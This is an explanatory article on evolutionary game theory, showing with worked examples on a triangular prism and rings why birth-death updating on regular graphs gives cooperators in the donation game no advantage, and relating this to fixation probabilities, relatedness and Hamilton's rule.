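# Why birth-death updating does not favour cooperation on regular graphs

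## The donation game, regular graphs and the birth-death rule

Evolutionary game theory, a branch of mathematical biology, studies how inherited behaviours spread when an individual's number of offspring depends on what those around it do. Much of the work concerns cooperation, because helpers seem bound to lose when they give up something to help others and those who never help still receive help. Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues (2004) point out in *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations* that, in a population where everyone meets everyone, a lone cooperator among defectors has a lower payoff than they do, so selection works against it.

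Cooperators might do better on a network, where individuals help only their neighbours and their offspring occupy neighbouring sites. Cooperators then end up beside other cooperators and receive more help than defectors do. Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues (2006), in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs*, found that this can be enough to make cooperation spread under one rule of reproduction, but that it doesn't help cooperators under another rule that differs only in the order of birth and death. If a parent reproduces first and its offspring then takes over a neighbour's site, competition among those same neighbours cancels the gain, and cooperators do as badly as they would without a network.

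### The game and the network

In the donation game a cooperator pays a cost c to give its partner a benefit b, where b is larger than c. A defector pays nothing and gives nothing. The payoffs to the player named in each row are:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | b − c | −c |
| Defector | b | 0 |

Whatever the partner does, a player earns c more by defecting. But two cooperators earn b − c each, while two defectors earn nothing, so the game is a simple form of the prisoner's dilemma. Players don't choose their behaviour; they inherit it and keep it for life. Chowdhury (2026) therefore stresses, in *Protected domains and cooperative invasion on weighted networks*, that the higher payoff from defecting in any given neighbourhood does not determine which type takes over. Neighbourhoods differ, and a cooperator with helpful neighbours can earn more than a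 defector without them.

The population has N individuals, one on each site of a network. The network is a regular graph, so every site has the same number of neighbours, k, and all contacts count equally. A ring has k = 2, and a square lattice has k = 4 if its edges wrap around so that no site lies on a border. The largest possible k is N − 1, which gives the complete graph, where everyone neighbours everyone else and the population is unstructured.

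Each individual plays the game with all its neighbours and receives the average payoff. If j of its k neighbours cooperate, a defector gets bj/k and a cooperator gets bj/k − c. Equivalently, each cooperator loses c in total and gives b/k to each neighbour. Ohtsuki and colleagues sum the payoffs, whereas later authors average them. On a regular graph, summing only multiplies every payoff by k, which under weak selection cannot change which type has the advantage. The choice does matter on networks where some sites have more neighbours than others.

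Payoff affects reproduction through fecundity, an individual's relative propensity to reproduce. An individual with payoff f has fecundity F = 1 + δf, where δ is a small positive number called the strength of selection. If δ = 0, the game has no effect and the number of each type changes by chance alone, which is called neutral drift. Weak selection is the limit of very small δ, in which only effects proportional to δ count. Ohtsuki and colleagues justify it biologically by noting that many things besides this one game affect how well an individual reproduces. Weak selection is also practical because, as Allen, Lippner and Nowak (2019) note in *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs*, the general problem of predicting the winner under stronger selection is PSPACE-complete, so no fast general method for solving it is known.

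### One step under each rule

Six players sit at the corners of a triangular prism. Players 1, 2 and 3 form the top triangle and players 4, 5 and 6 the bottom one. Each top corner is also joined to the corner directly below it, so everyone has three neighbours. Players 1 and 2 cooperate and the others defect. Let b = 3 and c = 1, so that a cooperator gives 1 to each neighbour and loses 1 in total, and let δ = 0.1.

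| Player | Type | Neighbours | Payoff | Fecundity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cooperator | 2, 3, 4 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | cooperator | 1, 3, 5 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | defector | 1, 2, 6 | 2 | 1.2 |
| 4 | defector | 1, 5, 6 | 1 | 1.1 |
| 5 | defector | 2, 4, 6 | 1 | 1.1 |
| 6 | defector | 3, 4, 5 | 0 | 1.0 |

Birth-death updating first selects a parent from all six players, each with probability proportional to its fecundity. The fecundities sum to 6.4, so player 3, who receives benefits from both cooperators, becomes the parent with probability 1.2/6.4, or 18.8 per cent, and player 1 with probability 15.6 per cent. If player 1 is chosen, its offspring, a cooperator, replaces the occupant of site 2, 3 or 4 with equal probability, regardless of that occupant's payoff. The number of cooperators rises to three if the offspring takes site 3 or 4, but stays at two if it takes site 2, where a cooperator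 already lived. Across all possible parents and replacements, cooperators gain a site in this step with probability 20.8 per cent and lose one with probability 24.0 per cent. Without selection, both probabilities would be 22.2 per cent.

Death-birth updating begins with a death, and payoff has no say in it: each player dies with probability one sixth. Suppose player 4 dies. Its neighbours 1, 5 and 6 compete for the empty site with fecundities 1.0, 1.1 and 1.0, so player 1 wins it with probability 1.0/3.1, about 32 per cent. Players 2 and 3 take no part in the contest. Over all possible deaths, cooperators gain a site with probability 21.9 per cent and lose one with probability 23.2 per cent. They still tend to lose ground, though more slowly. (Six players with three neighbours each are too few for death-birth updating to help cooperation at any b; it needs more than 2k players.)

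### Fixation and the meaning of "favoured"

The model has no mutation, so one type eventually takes over the whole population. The fixation probability of cooperation, ρC, is the chance that a single cooperator on a random site, with defectors on all the others, becomes the ancestor of the whole population. The fixation probability of defection, ρD, is the same chance for a single defector among cooperators. Under neutral drift on a regular graph, all N individuals are equally likely to become that ancestor, so both probabilities equal 1/N.

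Selection favours cooperation if ρC is greater than ρD. Another possible test is whether ρC is greater than the neutral value, 1/N. The two tests disagree for some games. Zukewich, Kurella and colleagues (2013), in *Consolidating Birth-Death and Death-Birth Processes in Structured Populations*, describe cases in which ρC and ρD are both greater than 1/N, or neither is. For the donation game under weak selection the tests agree, as Taylor, Day and Wild (2007) observe in *Evolution of cooperation in a finite homogeneous graph*. This is because cooperating costs c and delivers b whatever the partner does. Compared with the cooperators around it, a lone defector saves c and withholds b. To first order in δ, selection therefore changes a lone defector's fixation probability by the same amount as a lone cooperator's, but in the opposite direction, so ρD is below 1/N if ρC is above it.

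### Why cooperators end up next to cooperators

Offspring inherit their parent's type and settle on a neighbouring site, which is enough to produce assortment, the tendency of like types to be neighbours. In the example, when player 1's offspring took over site 4, player 1 went from one cooperating neighbour to two without preferring its own type or recognising anyone. Over many steps, such births build patches of cooperators and patches of defectors, while offspring that cross a border between patches break them up.

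Ohtsuki and colleagues estimated how much assortment remains when these two tendencies balance. They used pair approximation, a method that tracks how often each combination of neighbours occurs and infers larger patterns from the pairs. They found that the probability that a neighbour cooperates is higher for a cooperator than for a defector, by 1/(k − 1). If a tenth of the population cooperates and k = 4, a cooperator's neighbour cooperates with probability 40 per cent, and a defector's neighbour with probability just under 7 per cent. In a large unstructured population, both figures would be 10 per cent. The method is exact only for an infinite branching network without loops, so these figures are approximations on a real lattice. Zukewich and colleagues explain that under weak selection the local pattern settles quickly, while the overall share of cooperators hardly changes.

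Because of this difference, the average cooperator receives b/(k − 1) more in benefits than the average defector, but pays c. Its payoff is therefore higher whenever b/c > k − 1. With k = 4, b = 5 and c = 1, the advantage is 5/3 − 1 = 2/3. Under birth-death updating, parents are drawn from the whole population in proportion to fecundity, so these cooperators produce more than their share of the offspring. One might therefore expect cooperators to spread. Ohtsuki and Nowak (2006), in *Evolutionary games on cycles*, trace this expectation to earlier work on spatial games, in which cooperators inside a cluster can earn more than defectors on its edge.

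### The yardstick: a population without structure

To say whether a network helps, one needs to know how cooperation fares without one. Let m of the N individuals cooperate, and let everyone neighbour everyone. A defector has m cooperators among its N − 1 partners and earns bm/(N − 1). A cooperator has only m − 1, because it is not its own partner, and earns b(m − 1)/(N − 1) − c. Subtract the defector's payoff from the cooperator's:

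−c − b/(N − 1).

The number of cooperators has dropped out. A cooperator is behind by the same amount when it is alone as when almost everyone cooperates. Multiplying by N − 1 gives a tidier expression,

−c(N − 1) − b,

which will serve as the score for cooperation. Its sign decides the matter: selection favours cooperation if the score is positive and opposes it if the score is negative. With b and c both positive it is always negative.

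The score also gives the size of the effect in this population, because under birth-death updating and weak selection, ρC is approximately 1/N plus δ/(2N) times the score, and ρD is approximately 1/N minus the same quantity. For N = 100, b = 5, c = 1 and δ = 0.001, the score is −99 − 5 = −104. A lone cooperator then takes over with a probability of about 0.95 per cent and a lone defector with about 1.05 per cent, compared with 1 per cent for a neutral mutant.

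The −c(N − 1) term reflects the cost of helping. The −b term means that a larger benefit puts cooperators at a slightly greater disadvantage. This happens because a cooperator's help goes only to the other N − 1 individuals, who include all its competitors, and never to itself. If players drew their partners from all N individuals, themselves included, both types would receive bm/N, the −b term would vanish, and the difference would be exactly −c. The term hardly matters in a large population. Spread over 99 partners, a benefit of 5 adds only about 0.05 to a cooperator's disadvantage of 1. The score is positive only if the act is harmful, with b negative and larger in size than c(N − 1).

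### The same score on every regular graph

On a regular graph one would expect k to appear in the score, since k governs how strongly cooperators cluster. A ring, where each player has two neighbours, ought to be far kinder to them than a complete graph. Under birth-death updating it is no kinder at all. The score on any regular graph is again

−c(N − 1) − b.

With a hundred players, b = 5 and c = 1, the score is −104 on a ring, on a ten-by-ten lattice whose edges wrap around, and when everyone meets everyone. Ohtsuki and colleagues had found by pair approximation that, under birth-death updating, ρD is above 1/N and ρC is below it whenever b > c > 0. Taylor and colleagues then derived the score for networks with a strong form of symmetry and noted that it equals the score in a randomly mixing population. Allen and colleagues later proved this result for a class of weighted networks that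 includes every regular graph.

Allen and colleagues note that on a regular graph under neutral drift, a given individual replaces a given neighbour with probability 1/(Nk) per step under both birth-death and death-birth updating. The two rules are then the same process and produce the same assortment, which weak selection alters only slightly. Yet under death-birth updating, selection favours cooperation in a large population once b/c exceeds k, so weak clustering cannot explain why it does not under birth-death updating. In unstructured populations, by contrast, the order of birth and death makes almost no difference.

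With b = 5 and k = 4, the average cooperator has a higher payoff than the average defector and produces more offspring, yet the number of cooperators still tends to fall. The population size is fixed, so each birth replaces an existing individual, and cooperators must make up an even larger share of the deaths than of the births. The individual replaced is always a neighbour of the one that reproduces. By helping its neighbours, a cooperator makes them more likely to reproduce and therefore makes itself more likely to be replaced.

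## The cancellation worked out on a ring of players

On a ring every player has two neighbours, and a short calculation gives the score exactly. A cooperating founder's first offspring can only settle beside it, later offspring can only extend the row at either end, and defectors can only replace cooperators at the ends. As Ohtsuki and Nowak point out, the founder's descendants therefore always form a single unbroken block, so the calculation only needs to track its length. On a lattice the descendants of one founder can break up into patches of many shapes, so their number doesn't determine who lives next to whom.

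### Who can move the ends of the block

In this example, ten players form a ring with b = 5, c = 1 and δ = 0.1, and five players in a row cooperate. Each player's payoff is again an average over its neighbours.

| Players | Number | Payoff of each | Fecundity of each | Chance that the parent is one of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperators inside the block | 3 | 4 | 1.4 | 35.0% |
| Cooperators at the ends | 2 | 1.5 | 1.15 | 19.2% |
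| Defectors beside the block | 2 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 20.8% |
| Other defectors | 3 | 0 | 1.0 | 25.0% |

The three cooperators inside the block earn far more than anyone else, but each has two cooperators as neighbours, so its offspring always replaces a cooperator and the block stays the same length. The three defectors away from the block can only replace other defectors. Only the two cooperators at the ends of the block and the two defectors beside it can change the number of cooperators. An end cooperator places half its offspring outside the block, and a defector beside the block places half its offspring inside. In one step, cooperators gain a site with probability 9.6 per cent and lose one with probability 10.4 per cent.

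The average cooperator here earns 3 and the average defector 1. Cooperators make up half the population and account for 54.2 per cent of the births, but also 55.0 per cent of the deaths. Most of the extra births happen inside the block of cooperators, where each newborn replaces a cooperator. Akdeniz and van Veelen note in *The cancellation effect at the group level* that neighbouring cooperators also make one another stronger competitors.

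Under very strong selection, the player with the highest payoff always reproduces. Altrock, Traulsen and Nowak (2017) point out in *Evolutionary games on cycles with strong selection* that birth-death updating on a ring can then come to a standstill. In the example above, the inside cooperators earn 4 and the defectors beside the block earn 2.5, so only inside cooperators reproduce. Their offspring replace other cooperators, and the block neither grows nor shrinks. If b = 8 and c = 5, however, the inside cooperators earn only 3 and the defectors beside the block earn 4, so the defectors advance. In simulations of that game with ten players, Altrock and colleagues found that a lone defector's descendants took over in about 17 steps on average.

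### Why the benefit drops out at the ends

An end cooperator has one cooperating neighbour, the next player in the block. It therefore earns b/2 − c. The defector beside it also has one cooperating neighbour, namely the end cooperator itself, and earns b/2. Subtracting one from the other leaves a gap of

(b/2 − c) − b/2 = −c.

Raising b from 5 to 50 would make both players richer by the same amount and leave the gap at −1. (Under death-birth updating, the players one place further from the border also compete, which is why a large b can help cooperators there.)

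With more neighbours, a cooperator and a defector side by side at a border still have the same number of cooperating neighbours on average. Because of the 1/(k − 1) difference that Ohtsuki and colleagues found, the cooperator has on average one more cooperator among its other k − 1 neighbours than the defector has. But the defector also has the cooperator itself as a neighbour, which makes up the difference. Both therefore receive the same help on average, while only the cooperator loses payoff by helping.

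The ring has two exceptions. A lone cooperator has no cooperating neighbours and earns −c, while the defectors on either side of it earn b/2, so the gap is −c − b/2. A lone defector has two cooperating neighbours and earns b, while the cooperators beside it earn b/2 − c, so the gap is again −c − b/2. In both cases, the defector has one more cooperating neighbour than the cooperator next to it.

With ten players, b = 5 and c = 1, the gaps are:

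| Number of cooperators | Payoff of a cooperator at the border | Payoff of a defector at the border | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 2.5 | −3.5 |
| 2 to 8 | 1.5 | 2.5 | −1 at each of seven lengths |
| 9 | 1.5 | 5 | −3.5 |

The total is −3.5 − 7 − 3.5 = −14. For a ring of any size N, each of the N − 1 possible lengths contributes −c, and the two exceptional lengths contribute a further −b/2 each. The sum is

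−c(N − 1) − b,

which is the score of an unstructured population. There the gap is −c − b/(N − 1) at every number of cooperators, or about −1.56 in this example, and nine times that is also −14. The ring shifts the part of the disadvantage that depends on b into the first and last stages of the contest without changing its total.

Ohtsuki and Nowak also considered players who reproduce around the ring but play the game with the whole population. The cooperators still form a block, but their help reaches everyone equally, and the gap is −c − b/(N − 1) whatever the block's length. The score is again the same. Keeping help local therefore gives cooperators no overall advantage, even though it greatly raises the payoff of those inside a block.

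The −b in the score reflects a small difference that also arises on other networks. Allen and Nowak (2014), in *Games on graphs*, show that on networks that look the same from every site, a cooperator's immediate neighbours receive slightly more benefit on average than the cooperator itself. This is clearest for a lone cooperator on the ring, which receives nothing while each of its neighbours receives b/2.

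If the population starts with several blocks of cooperators, the benefit still cancels at every border between blocks of two or more players. It counts only where a single cooperator sits between defectors, or a single defector between cooperators, and there it favours defectors. So from any mixed arrangement on the ring, the expected number of cooperators falls in the next step. In *Fixation Probabilities for Any Configuration of Two Strategies on Regular Graphs*, Chen, McAvoy and Nowak (2016) found that weak selection under birth-death updating never favours cooperation on regular graphs, whatever the starting arrangement.

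### From payoff gaps to fixation probabilities

Adding up the gaps is correct even though the block spends different amounts of time at different lengths and may pass through the same length many times. *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (Traulsen and Hauert, 2008) sets out the standard calculation that justifies this.

Let φ(m) be the probability that a block of m cooperators eventually takes over. In any one step the block grows with probability u(m), shrinks with probability d(m), or stays as it is. Steps in which nothing changes cannot affect the final outcome, so φ(m) is an average of φ(m + 1) and φ(m − 1), weighted by u(m) and d(m). Rearranging gives

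φ(m + 1) − φ(m) = [d(m)/u(m)] × [φ(m) − φ(m − 1)].

Each added cooperator therefore raises the chance of taking over by d(m)/u(m) times as much as the one before. The first cooperator raises it from zero to ρC. The last raises it from φ(N − 1) to 1, an increase equal to the probability that N − 1 cooperators fail against one defector, which is ρD. To get from the first increase to the last, one multiplies by d(m)/u(m) for every m from 1 to N − 1. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

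ln(ρC/ρD) = sum of ln[u(m)/d(m)] over m = 1, …, N − 1.

On the ring, u(m)/d(m) is the fecundity of a cooperator at the border divided by that of a defector at the border. When there are at least two players of each type, two cooperators and two defectors are at the border, and each places half its offspring across it. A lone cooperator places all its offspring on defectors' sites, so the ratio has the same form, and the same holds for a lone defector.

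If those two players have payoffs x and y, the logarithm of (1 + δx)/(1 + δy) is approximately δ(x − y) when δ is small. Each length therefore adds δ times its payoff gap, and

ln(ρC/ρD) ≈ δ × [−c(N − 1) − b].

How long the block spends at each length doesn't matter, because only the odds of growing rather than shrinking enter the formula.

For ten players with b = 5, c = 1 and δ = 0.01, the right-hand side is −0.14, so a lone cooperator should be about 0.87 times as likely to take over as a lone defector. Calculating the product without the approximation gives ρC = 9.3 per cent and ρD = 10.7 per cent, a ratio of 0.872. A neutral mutant would have a 10 per cent chance of taking over.

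Some authors, including Altrock and colleagues, and Jeong, Oh and colleagues (2014) in *Optional games on cycles and complete graphs*, define fecundity as e raised to the power δf, where f is the payoff, instead of 1 + δf. The logarithm of the fecundity ratio is then exactly δ(x − y), and the formula for ρC/ρD holds at any strength of selection. With δ = 0.5 in the ten-player example, a lone defector is about 1,100 times as likely to take over as a lone cooperator, both on the ring and in an unstructured population. But the probability that a lone defector takes over is 0.70 on the ring and 0.54 in the unstructured population.

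The agreement under weak selection extends beyond the donation game. For any game between two types, the comparison of ρC with ρD depends on how heavily payoffs from meeting one's own type count relative to payoffs from meeting the other type. Jeong and colleagues give this weight as 1 − 2/N for both birth-death updating on a ring and an unstructured population. The ring does change how long a takeover lasts. Altrock and colleagues calculate that, without selection, a successful mutant needs an average of 165 steps to take over a ring of ten players, compared with 90 in their unstructured population.

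### The path of a single gift

Grafen (2007), in *An inclusive fitness analysis of altruism on a cyclical network*, reached the same score without following the block. Grafen asked how one player's cooperation changes the expected number of descendants of everyone nearby, counting a player who survives as its own descendant.

Number the sites around the ring and put the helper at site 0. Its help raises the payoff of the player at site 1 by b/2. Over N steps, in which each player has about one offspring on average, the player at site 1 can expect δb/2 more offspring than it would have had. Each of these needs a site, and there are only two it can take. Half of them take site 2, and the other half take site 0, where the helper lives. The helper has thus raised its own expected losses by δb/4, and those of the player at site 2 by the same amount. (The extra fecundity at site 1 also makes everyone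 slightly less likely to be the next parent, but it makes everyone less likely to be replaced to the same extent.)

Helping the player at site −1 has the same effects on the other side of the helper. The cost of helping reduces the helper's offspring by δc. Those offspring would have replaced its two neighbours, so each neighbour gains δc/2. The table shows the sum of these effects, without the common factor δ.

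| Player | Effect of the cost | Effect of the help | Total if b = 5 and c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The helper | −c | −b/2 | −3.5 |
| Each immediate neighbour | +c/2 | +b/2 | +3 |
| Each player two sites away | 0 | −b/4 | −1.25 |

Since the population size is fixed, the effects on all five players sum to zero. Of the helper's loss of 3.5, only 1 is the cost of helping, and the other 2.5 comes from having made its neighbours more likely to replace it.

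Whether a gift changes the expected number of cooperators depends on where it is made. Deep inside a block of cooperators, the helper and the two nearest players on each side all cooperate, so the gift shifts descendants from some cooperators to others and the expected number of cooperators stays the same. Near an end of the block, two gifts change that number. The second cooperator from the end helps the end cooperator, half of whose extra offspring replace a defector, for an expected gain of b/4. The end cooperator helps the defector beside it, half of whose extra offspring replace the end cooperator, for an expected loss of b/4 that cancels the gain whatever the size of b.

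Only the cost remains. Each end cooperator has c fewer offspring to place, and half of these would have landed outside the block, so the two ends together lose c. This is the gap of −c found earlier. A lone cooperator makes both of the harmful gifts, one to the defector on each side, and has no fellow cooperator to make a helpful one, so its gap has the extra −b/2.

On a regular graph with more neighbours per player, the helper bears a smaller share of this loss. Each of its k neighbours receives b/k, and the neighbour's extra offspring replace the helper one time in k. Over all k neighbours, the helper loses b/k to these offspring, which for b = 5 is 2.5 on a ring and 1.25 on a square lattice. The rest of the loss, 2.5 on the ring and 3.75 on the lattice, falls on the other neighbours of the players it helped. How much this harms cooperation depends on how many of them are cooperators.

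## Why those displaced are as closely related to the helper as the one who is helped

Tracking the length of a block works only on a ring. On other networks, we need another way to work out how likely the neighbours of a helped player are to be cooperators. Taylor and colleagues used ancestry, because two players with a recent common ancestor are more likely to have the same type than two without one.

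### Hamilton's rule

Biologists have long reasoned about helping in this way. In 1964 W. D. Hamilton proposed that selection favours helping a relative if

bR > c,

where c is the cost to the helper, b is the benefit to the recipient and R is their relatedness. Nowak, Tarnita and Wilson (2010), in *The evolution of eusociality*, give the usual examples. R is 1/2 for a brother or sister, so the help must be worth more than twice its cost. For a first cousin R is 1/8, and the help must be worth more than eight times its cost.

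In a small population everyone has ancestors in common, and what counts is whether two individuals are more closely related than an average pair. Taylor, Day and Wild (2007), in *From inclusive fitness to fixation probability in homogeneous structured populations*, start from G, the probability that two individuals inherited the same type from a common ancestor with no mutation in between. If Ḡ is the average of G over all pairs, including each individual paired with itself, then

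R = (G − Ḡ)/(1 − Ḡ).

R is 1 between an individual and itself, and an individual's average R with the whole population, including itself, is 0. Some pairs must therefore have a negative R, which means they are less likely than an average pair to share a type by descent.

Grafen found that R between neighbours on a ring of N players is (N − 5)/(N + 1), which is about 0.45 for ten players. With b = 5 and c = 1, a lone cooperator on the ten-player ring is less likely to take over than a lone defector, even though bR is about 2.3 and Hamilton's rule (bR > c) appears to favour cooperation. With a hundred players, R rises to 0.94, and the rule appears to favour any help for which b exceeds c by more than about 6 per cent.

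The mistake is to treat b and c as the changes in fitness that Hamilton's argument concerns. Fitness is the number of descendants an individual leaves after all births and deaths. In the donation game, b and c are only changes in fecundity, so they leave out the sites that other players lose to the recipient's extra offspring. Hamilton's more general measure, the inclusive fitness effect, includes these losses. It is the sum of an act's effects on everyone's fitness, each multiplied by the actor's relatedness to that individual, and selection favours the act if the sum is positive.

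For a cooperator on the ring of ten, the effects found earlier were −3.5 on the cooperator itself, +3 on each neighbour and −1.25 on each player two sites away. The cooperator's relatedness to these players is 1, 0.455 and 0.030, so the sum is

−3.5 + 2 × (3 × 0.455) − 2 × (1.25 × 0.030) ≈ −0.85.

Counted in full, the act is harmful to the cooperator's own type.

### Both sides of a gift

It helps to split this sum into the gift and the cost. A gift of b gives the recipient b extra offspring, and each of them displaces one of the recipient's neighbours. The gift therefore contributes

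b × (R to the recipient − average R to the recipient's neighbours).

On the ring, the recipient is the helper's neighbour, with R = 0.455. The recipient's neighbours are the helper itself, with R = 1, and the player two sites from the helper, with R = 0.030, so their average R is 0.515. The gift gives a close relative more offspring, but these displace individuals who are on average slightly more closely related to the helper. With b = 5, the gift contributes 5 × (0.455 − 0.515), or about −0.30.

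The cost has the opposite effects. The helper has c fewer offspring, and this spares some of its own neighbours, so the cost contributes

−c × (1 − average R to the helper's neighbours).

With c = 1 this is −(1 − 0.455), or about −0.55. The gift and the cost add up to −0.85, as before. Raising b cannot make this total positive, because b is multiplied by a negative number. We next check whether that number is also negative on other networks.

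### One birth further away

Under weak selection one can work out relatedness as if the game had no effect. Take a helper and a recipient on some other site, and go back in time to the more recent of their two births. Suppose it was the recipient's. The recipient's parent lived on one of the k sites next to the recipient's, each with equal probability. The recipient is therefore as likely to share the helper's type as a random occupant of those k sites, except that it may have mutated at birth. If mutation happens with a small probability m, then

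G to the recipient = (1 − m) × average G to the recipient's neighbours.

With so few mutations every G is close to 1, so multiplying by 1 − m is almost the same as subtracting m. This gives the identity on which the proof rests:

average G to the recipient's neighbours = G to the recipient + m.

If the helper was born more recently, the same reasoning applies with the two players exchanged. It leads to the same equation as long as the network is symmetric enough, a condition discussed below.

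Mutation is included here only to keep track of ancestry. Taylor and colleagues explain that without it, everyone in a finite population eventually inherits the same type from one ancestor, so every G equals 1 and the formula for R becomes 0/0. A very small m avoids this and drops out of the final comparison.

One can also read the identity as a count of births. Trace two individuals back to their most recent common ancestor and count the births along both lines. Each birth carries a chance m of mutation, so for small m, G equals 1 minus m times the expected number of births. On the ring of ten the numbers are:

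| Distance from the helper | Births separating the player from the helper | Average for the player's two neighbours | R to the helper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the helper) | 0 | 9 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 9 | 8 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 16 | 15 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 21 | 20 | −0.27 |
| 4 | 24 | 23 | −0.45 |
| 5 | 25 | 24 | −0.52 |

Every player except the helper is one birth further from the helper than that player's neighbours are on average. The extra birth is the one that put a neighbour's offspring on the player's site.

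The helper's own row is different, because no birth separates it from itself. To find the average for its neighbours on any regular graph, add up G over all N sites. Then add up the neighbour averages over all N sites. Each site is a neighbour of k others and counts for 1/k in each of their averages, so it counts once in the second total, just as it does in the first. The two totals are therefore equal. But at each of the N − 1 sites other than the helper's, the neighbour average is higher than G by m. At the helper's site it must be lower by m(N − 1) to make up for this:

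average G to the helper's neighbours = 1 − m(N − 1).

The rest is substitution. The gift moves b offspring's worth of sites from the recipient's neighbours to the recipient, which changes the sum by −bm. The cost moves c from the helper to its neighbours, which changes it by −cm(N − 1). The total is

m × [−b − c(N − 1)].

Since m is positive, the sign depends on the bracket, which is the score found on the ring and in the unstructured population.

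Ancestry is less regular on the six-player triangular prism used earlier to illustrate the two rules. Player 1 is 4.8 births from players 2 and 3, who share its triangle, 5.4 from player 4, directly below it, and 6.6 from players 5 and 6. If player 1 helps player 4, player 4's extra offspring displace players 1, 5 and 6, who are on average 4.4 births from player 1. If it helps player 2, the extra offspring displace players 1, 3 and 5, who are on average 3.8 births from player 1. Each average is one less than player 1's distance from the player it helps. Player 1's own three neighbours are on average 5 births from it, which is N − 1.

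A negative sum also implies that ρC is smaller than ρD, which Taylor, Day and Wild prove indirectly. If mutation is rare, the population nearly always consists of one type. A cooperating mutant that appears among defectors takes over with probability ρC, and a defecting mutant that appears among cooperators takes over with probability ρD. If both mutations are equally common, the time the population spends as all cooperators and the time it spends as all defectors are in the ratio ρC to ρD. The inclusive fitness effect is positive exactly when selection raises the long-run share of cooperators above one half, which happens exactly when ρC is greater than ρD. For the ring of ten with b = 5, c = 1 and δ = 0.01, where ρC was 9.3 per cent and ρD 10.7 per cent, the population would consist of cooperators about 47 per cent of the time.

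### Who receives the gift

The identity holds for every site except the helper's, so it doesn't matter which of the other players receives the help. On the ring of ten, a cooperator could send its whole gift to the player on the opposite side, to whom its relatedness is −0.52. Its average relatedness to the players displaced there is −0.45. The difference is about −0.06, the same as for a gift to an immediate neighbour. Taylor and colleagues therefore use two separate sets of contacts, one for the game and one for placing offspring, and the game contacts don't affect the score.

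This makes the result stronger than the argument about the ends of a block. Under birth-death updating, cooperators would not do better by concentrating their help on their nearest relatives, if they chose them by position alone, because the offspring of those relatives would displace neighbours who are, on average, just as closely related to the helper.

One can also add up the effects of everybody's behaviour on one player, instead of following one player's help outwards. Taylor (2013), in *Inclusive and personal fitness in synergistic evolutionary games on graphs*, shows that the two methods contain the same terms in a different order and works through a ring of four. There a player gains b/2 for each neighbour that cooperates. It loses b/2 if the player opposite cooperates and another b/2 if it cooperates itself, because in both cases the help makes its two neighbours likelier to displace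 it. Each neighbour is three births away from the player, the player opposite is four births away, and the player is zero births away from itself. The players whose cooperation harms it are therefore two births away on average, compared with three for those whose cooperation benefits it, so a cooperator is more exposed to the harm than to the benefit.

In *Inclusive Fitness Analysis on Mathematical Groups*, Taylor, Lillicrap and Cownden (2010) extend the argument from helping to any behaviour that changes fecundity by small, additive amounts. Selection favours such a behaviour if the change in the actor's own fecundity minus the average change in everyone else's is positive. Helping changes the actor's fecundity by −c and that of the other N − 1 players by b/(N − 1) on average, so the difference is the familiar −c − b/(N − 1). In a very large population, only the effect on the actor remains.

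### When harming others pays

Biologists call it spite when an actor pays a cost to harm someone else. As the score showed at the outset, this pays only if the harm, h, is greater than c(N − 1). In other words, the average loss per competitor must be larger than the actor's own loss. That is possible in a small population, where setting back one rival noticeably improves the position of everyone else, the actor included. In an infinite population neither spite nor helping can spread. (The score is also positive if c is sufficiently negative, but then the act benefits the actor directly. Taylor, Day and Wild call this a form of mutualism.)

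Lehmann, Keller and Sumpter connect harm with negative relatedness in *The evolution of helping and harming on graphs*. An individual that is more closely related than average to some of the population must be less closely related than average to others, and it can gain by harming those others. Under birth-death updating, however, the choice of victim makes as little difference as the choice of recipient. A player on the ring of ten gains exactly as much from harming its neighbour, with R = 0.45, as from harming the player opposite, with R = −0.52. The neighbour is a relative, but harming it leaves it with fewer offspring and so makes it less likely to displace the player that harmed it.

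### The symmetry the proof needs

The derivation treated the helper's birth and the recipient's birth as interchangeable. If the recipient was born more recently, its parent came from the sites around the recipient, and if the helper was, its parent came from the sites around the helper. The two cases give the same average if one can swap the two players without changing the network. Taylor and colleagues require the network to be bi-transitive, which means that for any two sites, some rearrangement of the whole network swaps them and leaves every contact in place. On a ring, a reflection does this, and on a wrapped lattice, a half-turn about the midpoint between the two sites does. The triangular prism is also bi-transitive.

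Grafen and Archetti (2008) weakened the requirement in *Natural selection of altruism in inelastic viscous homogeneous populations*. According to them, it is enough that the network looks the same from every site and that offspring are as likely to go from one site to another as in the reverse direction. Taylor, Lillicrap and Cownden describe such networks using sets of moves, which mathematicians call groups. On a wrapped lattice, "two sites east" and "one site north" are moves available from every site, and they lead to the same place in either order. The proof for birth-death updating uses both properties, along with symmetric dispersal.

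The same paper gives an example in which dispersal is asymmetric and this result fails. Five players form a ring, and an offspring that leaves home is four times as likely to go clockwise as anticlockwise. Each cooperator helps its clockwise neighbour, who is four births away. Four-fifths of that neighbour's extra offspring displace the next player, who is six births from the helper, and one-fifth displace the helper. On average, the displaced players are 4.8 births from the helper, which makes them more distant relatives than the recipient, and selection favours helping if b is more than five times c. If a cooperator helped its anticlockwise neighbour instead, most of the extra offspring would displace the helper. Helping that neighbour is therefore especially harmful, and selection favours spite towards it once h exceeds about 1.4c.

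On a regular graph with equal contacts, dispersal is always symmetric, but the graph need not look the same from every site. In a random graph of a thousand sites with three neighbours each, some sites will belong to triangles and others will not, so the argument from symmetry does not apply.

### The dispute over Hamilton's rule

Ohtsuki and colleagues ended their 2006 paper by noting that their condition for death-birth updating, b/c > k, resembles Hamilton's rule, b/c > 1/R, as though 1/k were a measure of relatedness. On a large ring, however, 1/k is 1/2 while relatedness between neighbours is close to 1, so the two rules are similar only in form. Grafen replied in 2007, as did Lehmann and colleagues, and both still recovered the network results from inclusive fitness by first working out how each act changes everyone's fitness after competition. Lehmann and colleagues warn against building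 a model and then applying Hamilton's rule to whatever quantities have been labelled R, b and c.

Three years later Nowak and colleagues used the two update rules to argue against judging by relatedness whether cooperation can evolve. They imagine a biologist who measures relatedness in three populations without knowing how individuals replace one another. The first population is well mixed, and the other two live on rings, one with birth-death updating and one with death-birth updating. The biologist finds low relatedness in the first population and the same high relatedness in the other two, and concludes that cooperation can evolve on both rings, when it can evolve only on the ring with death-birth updating.

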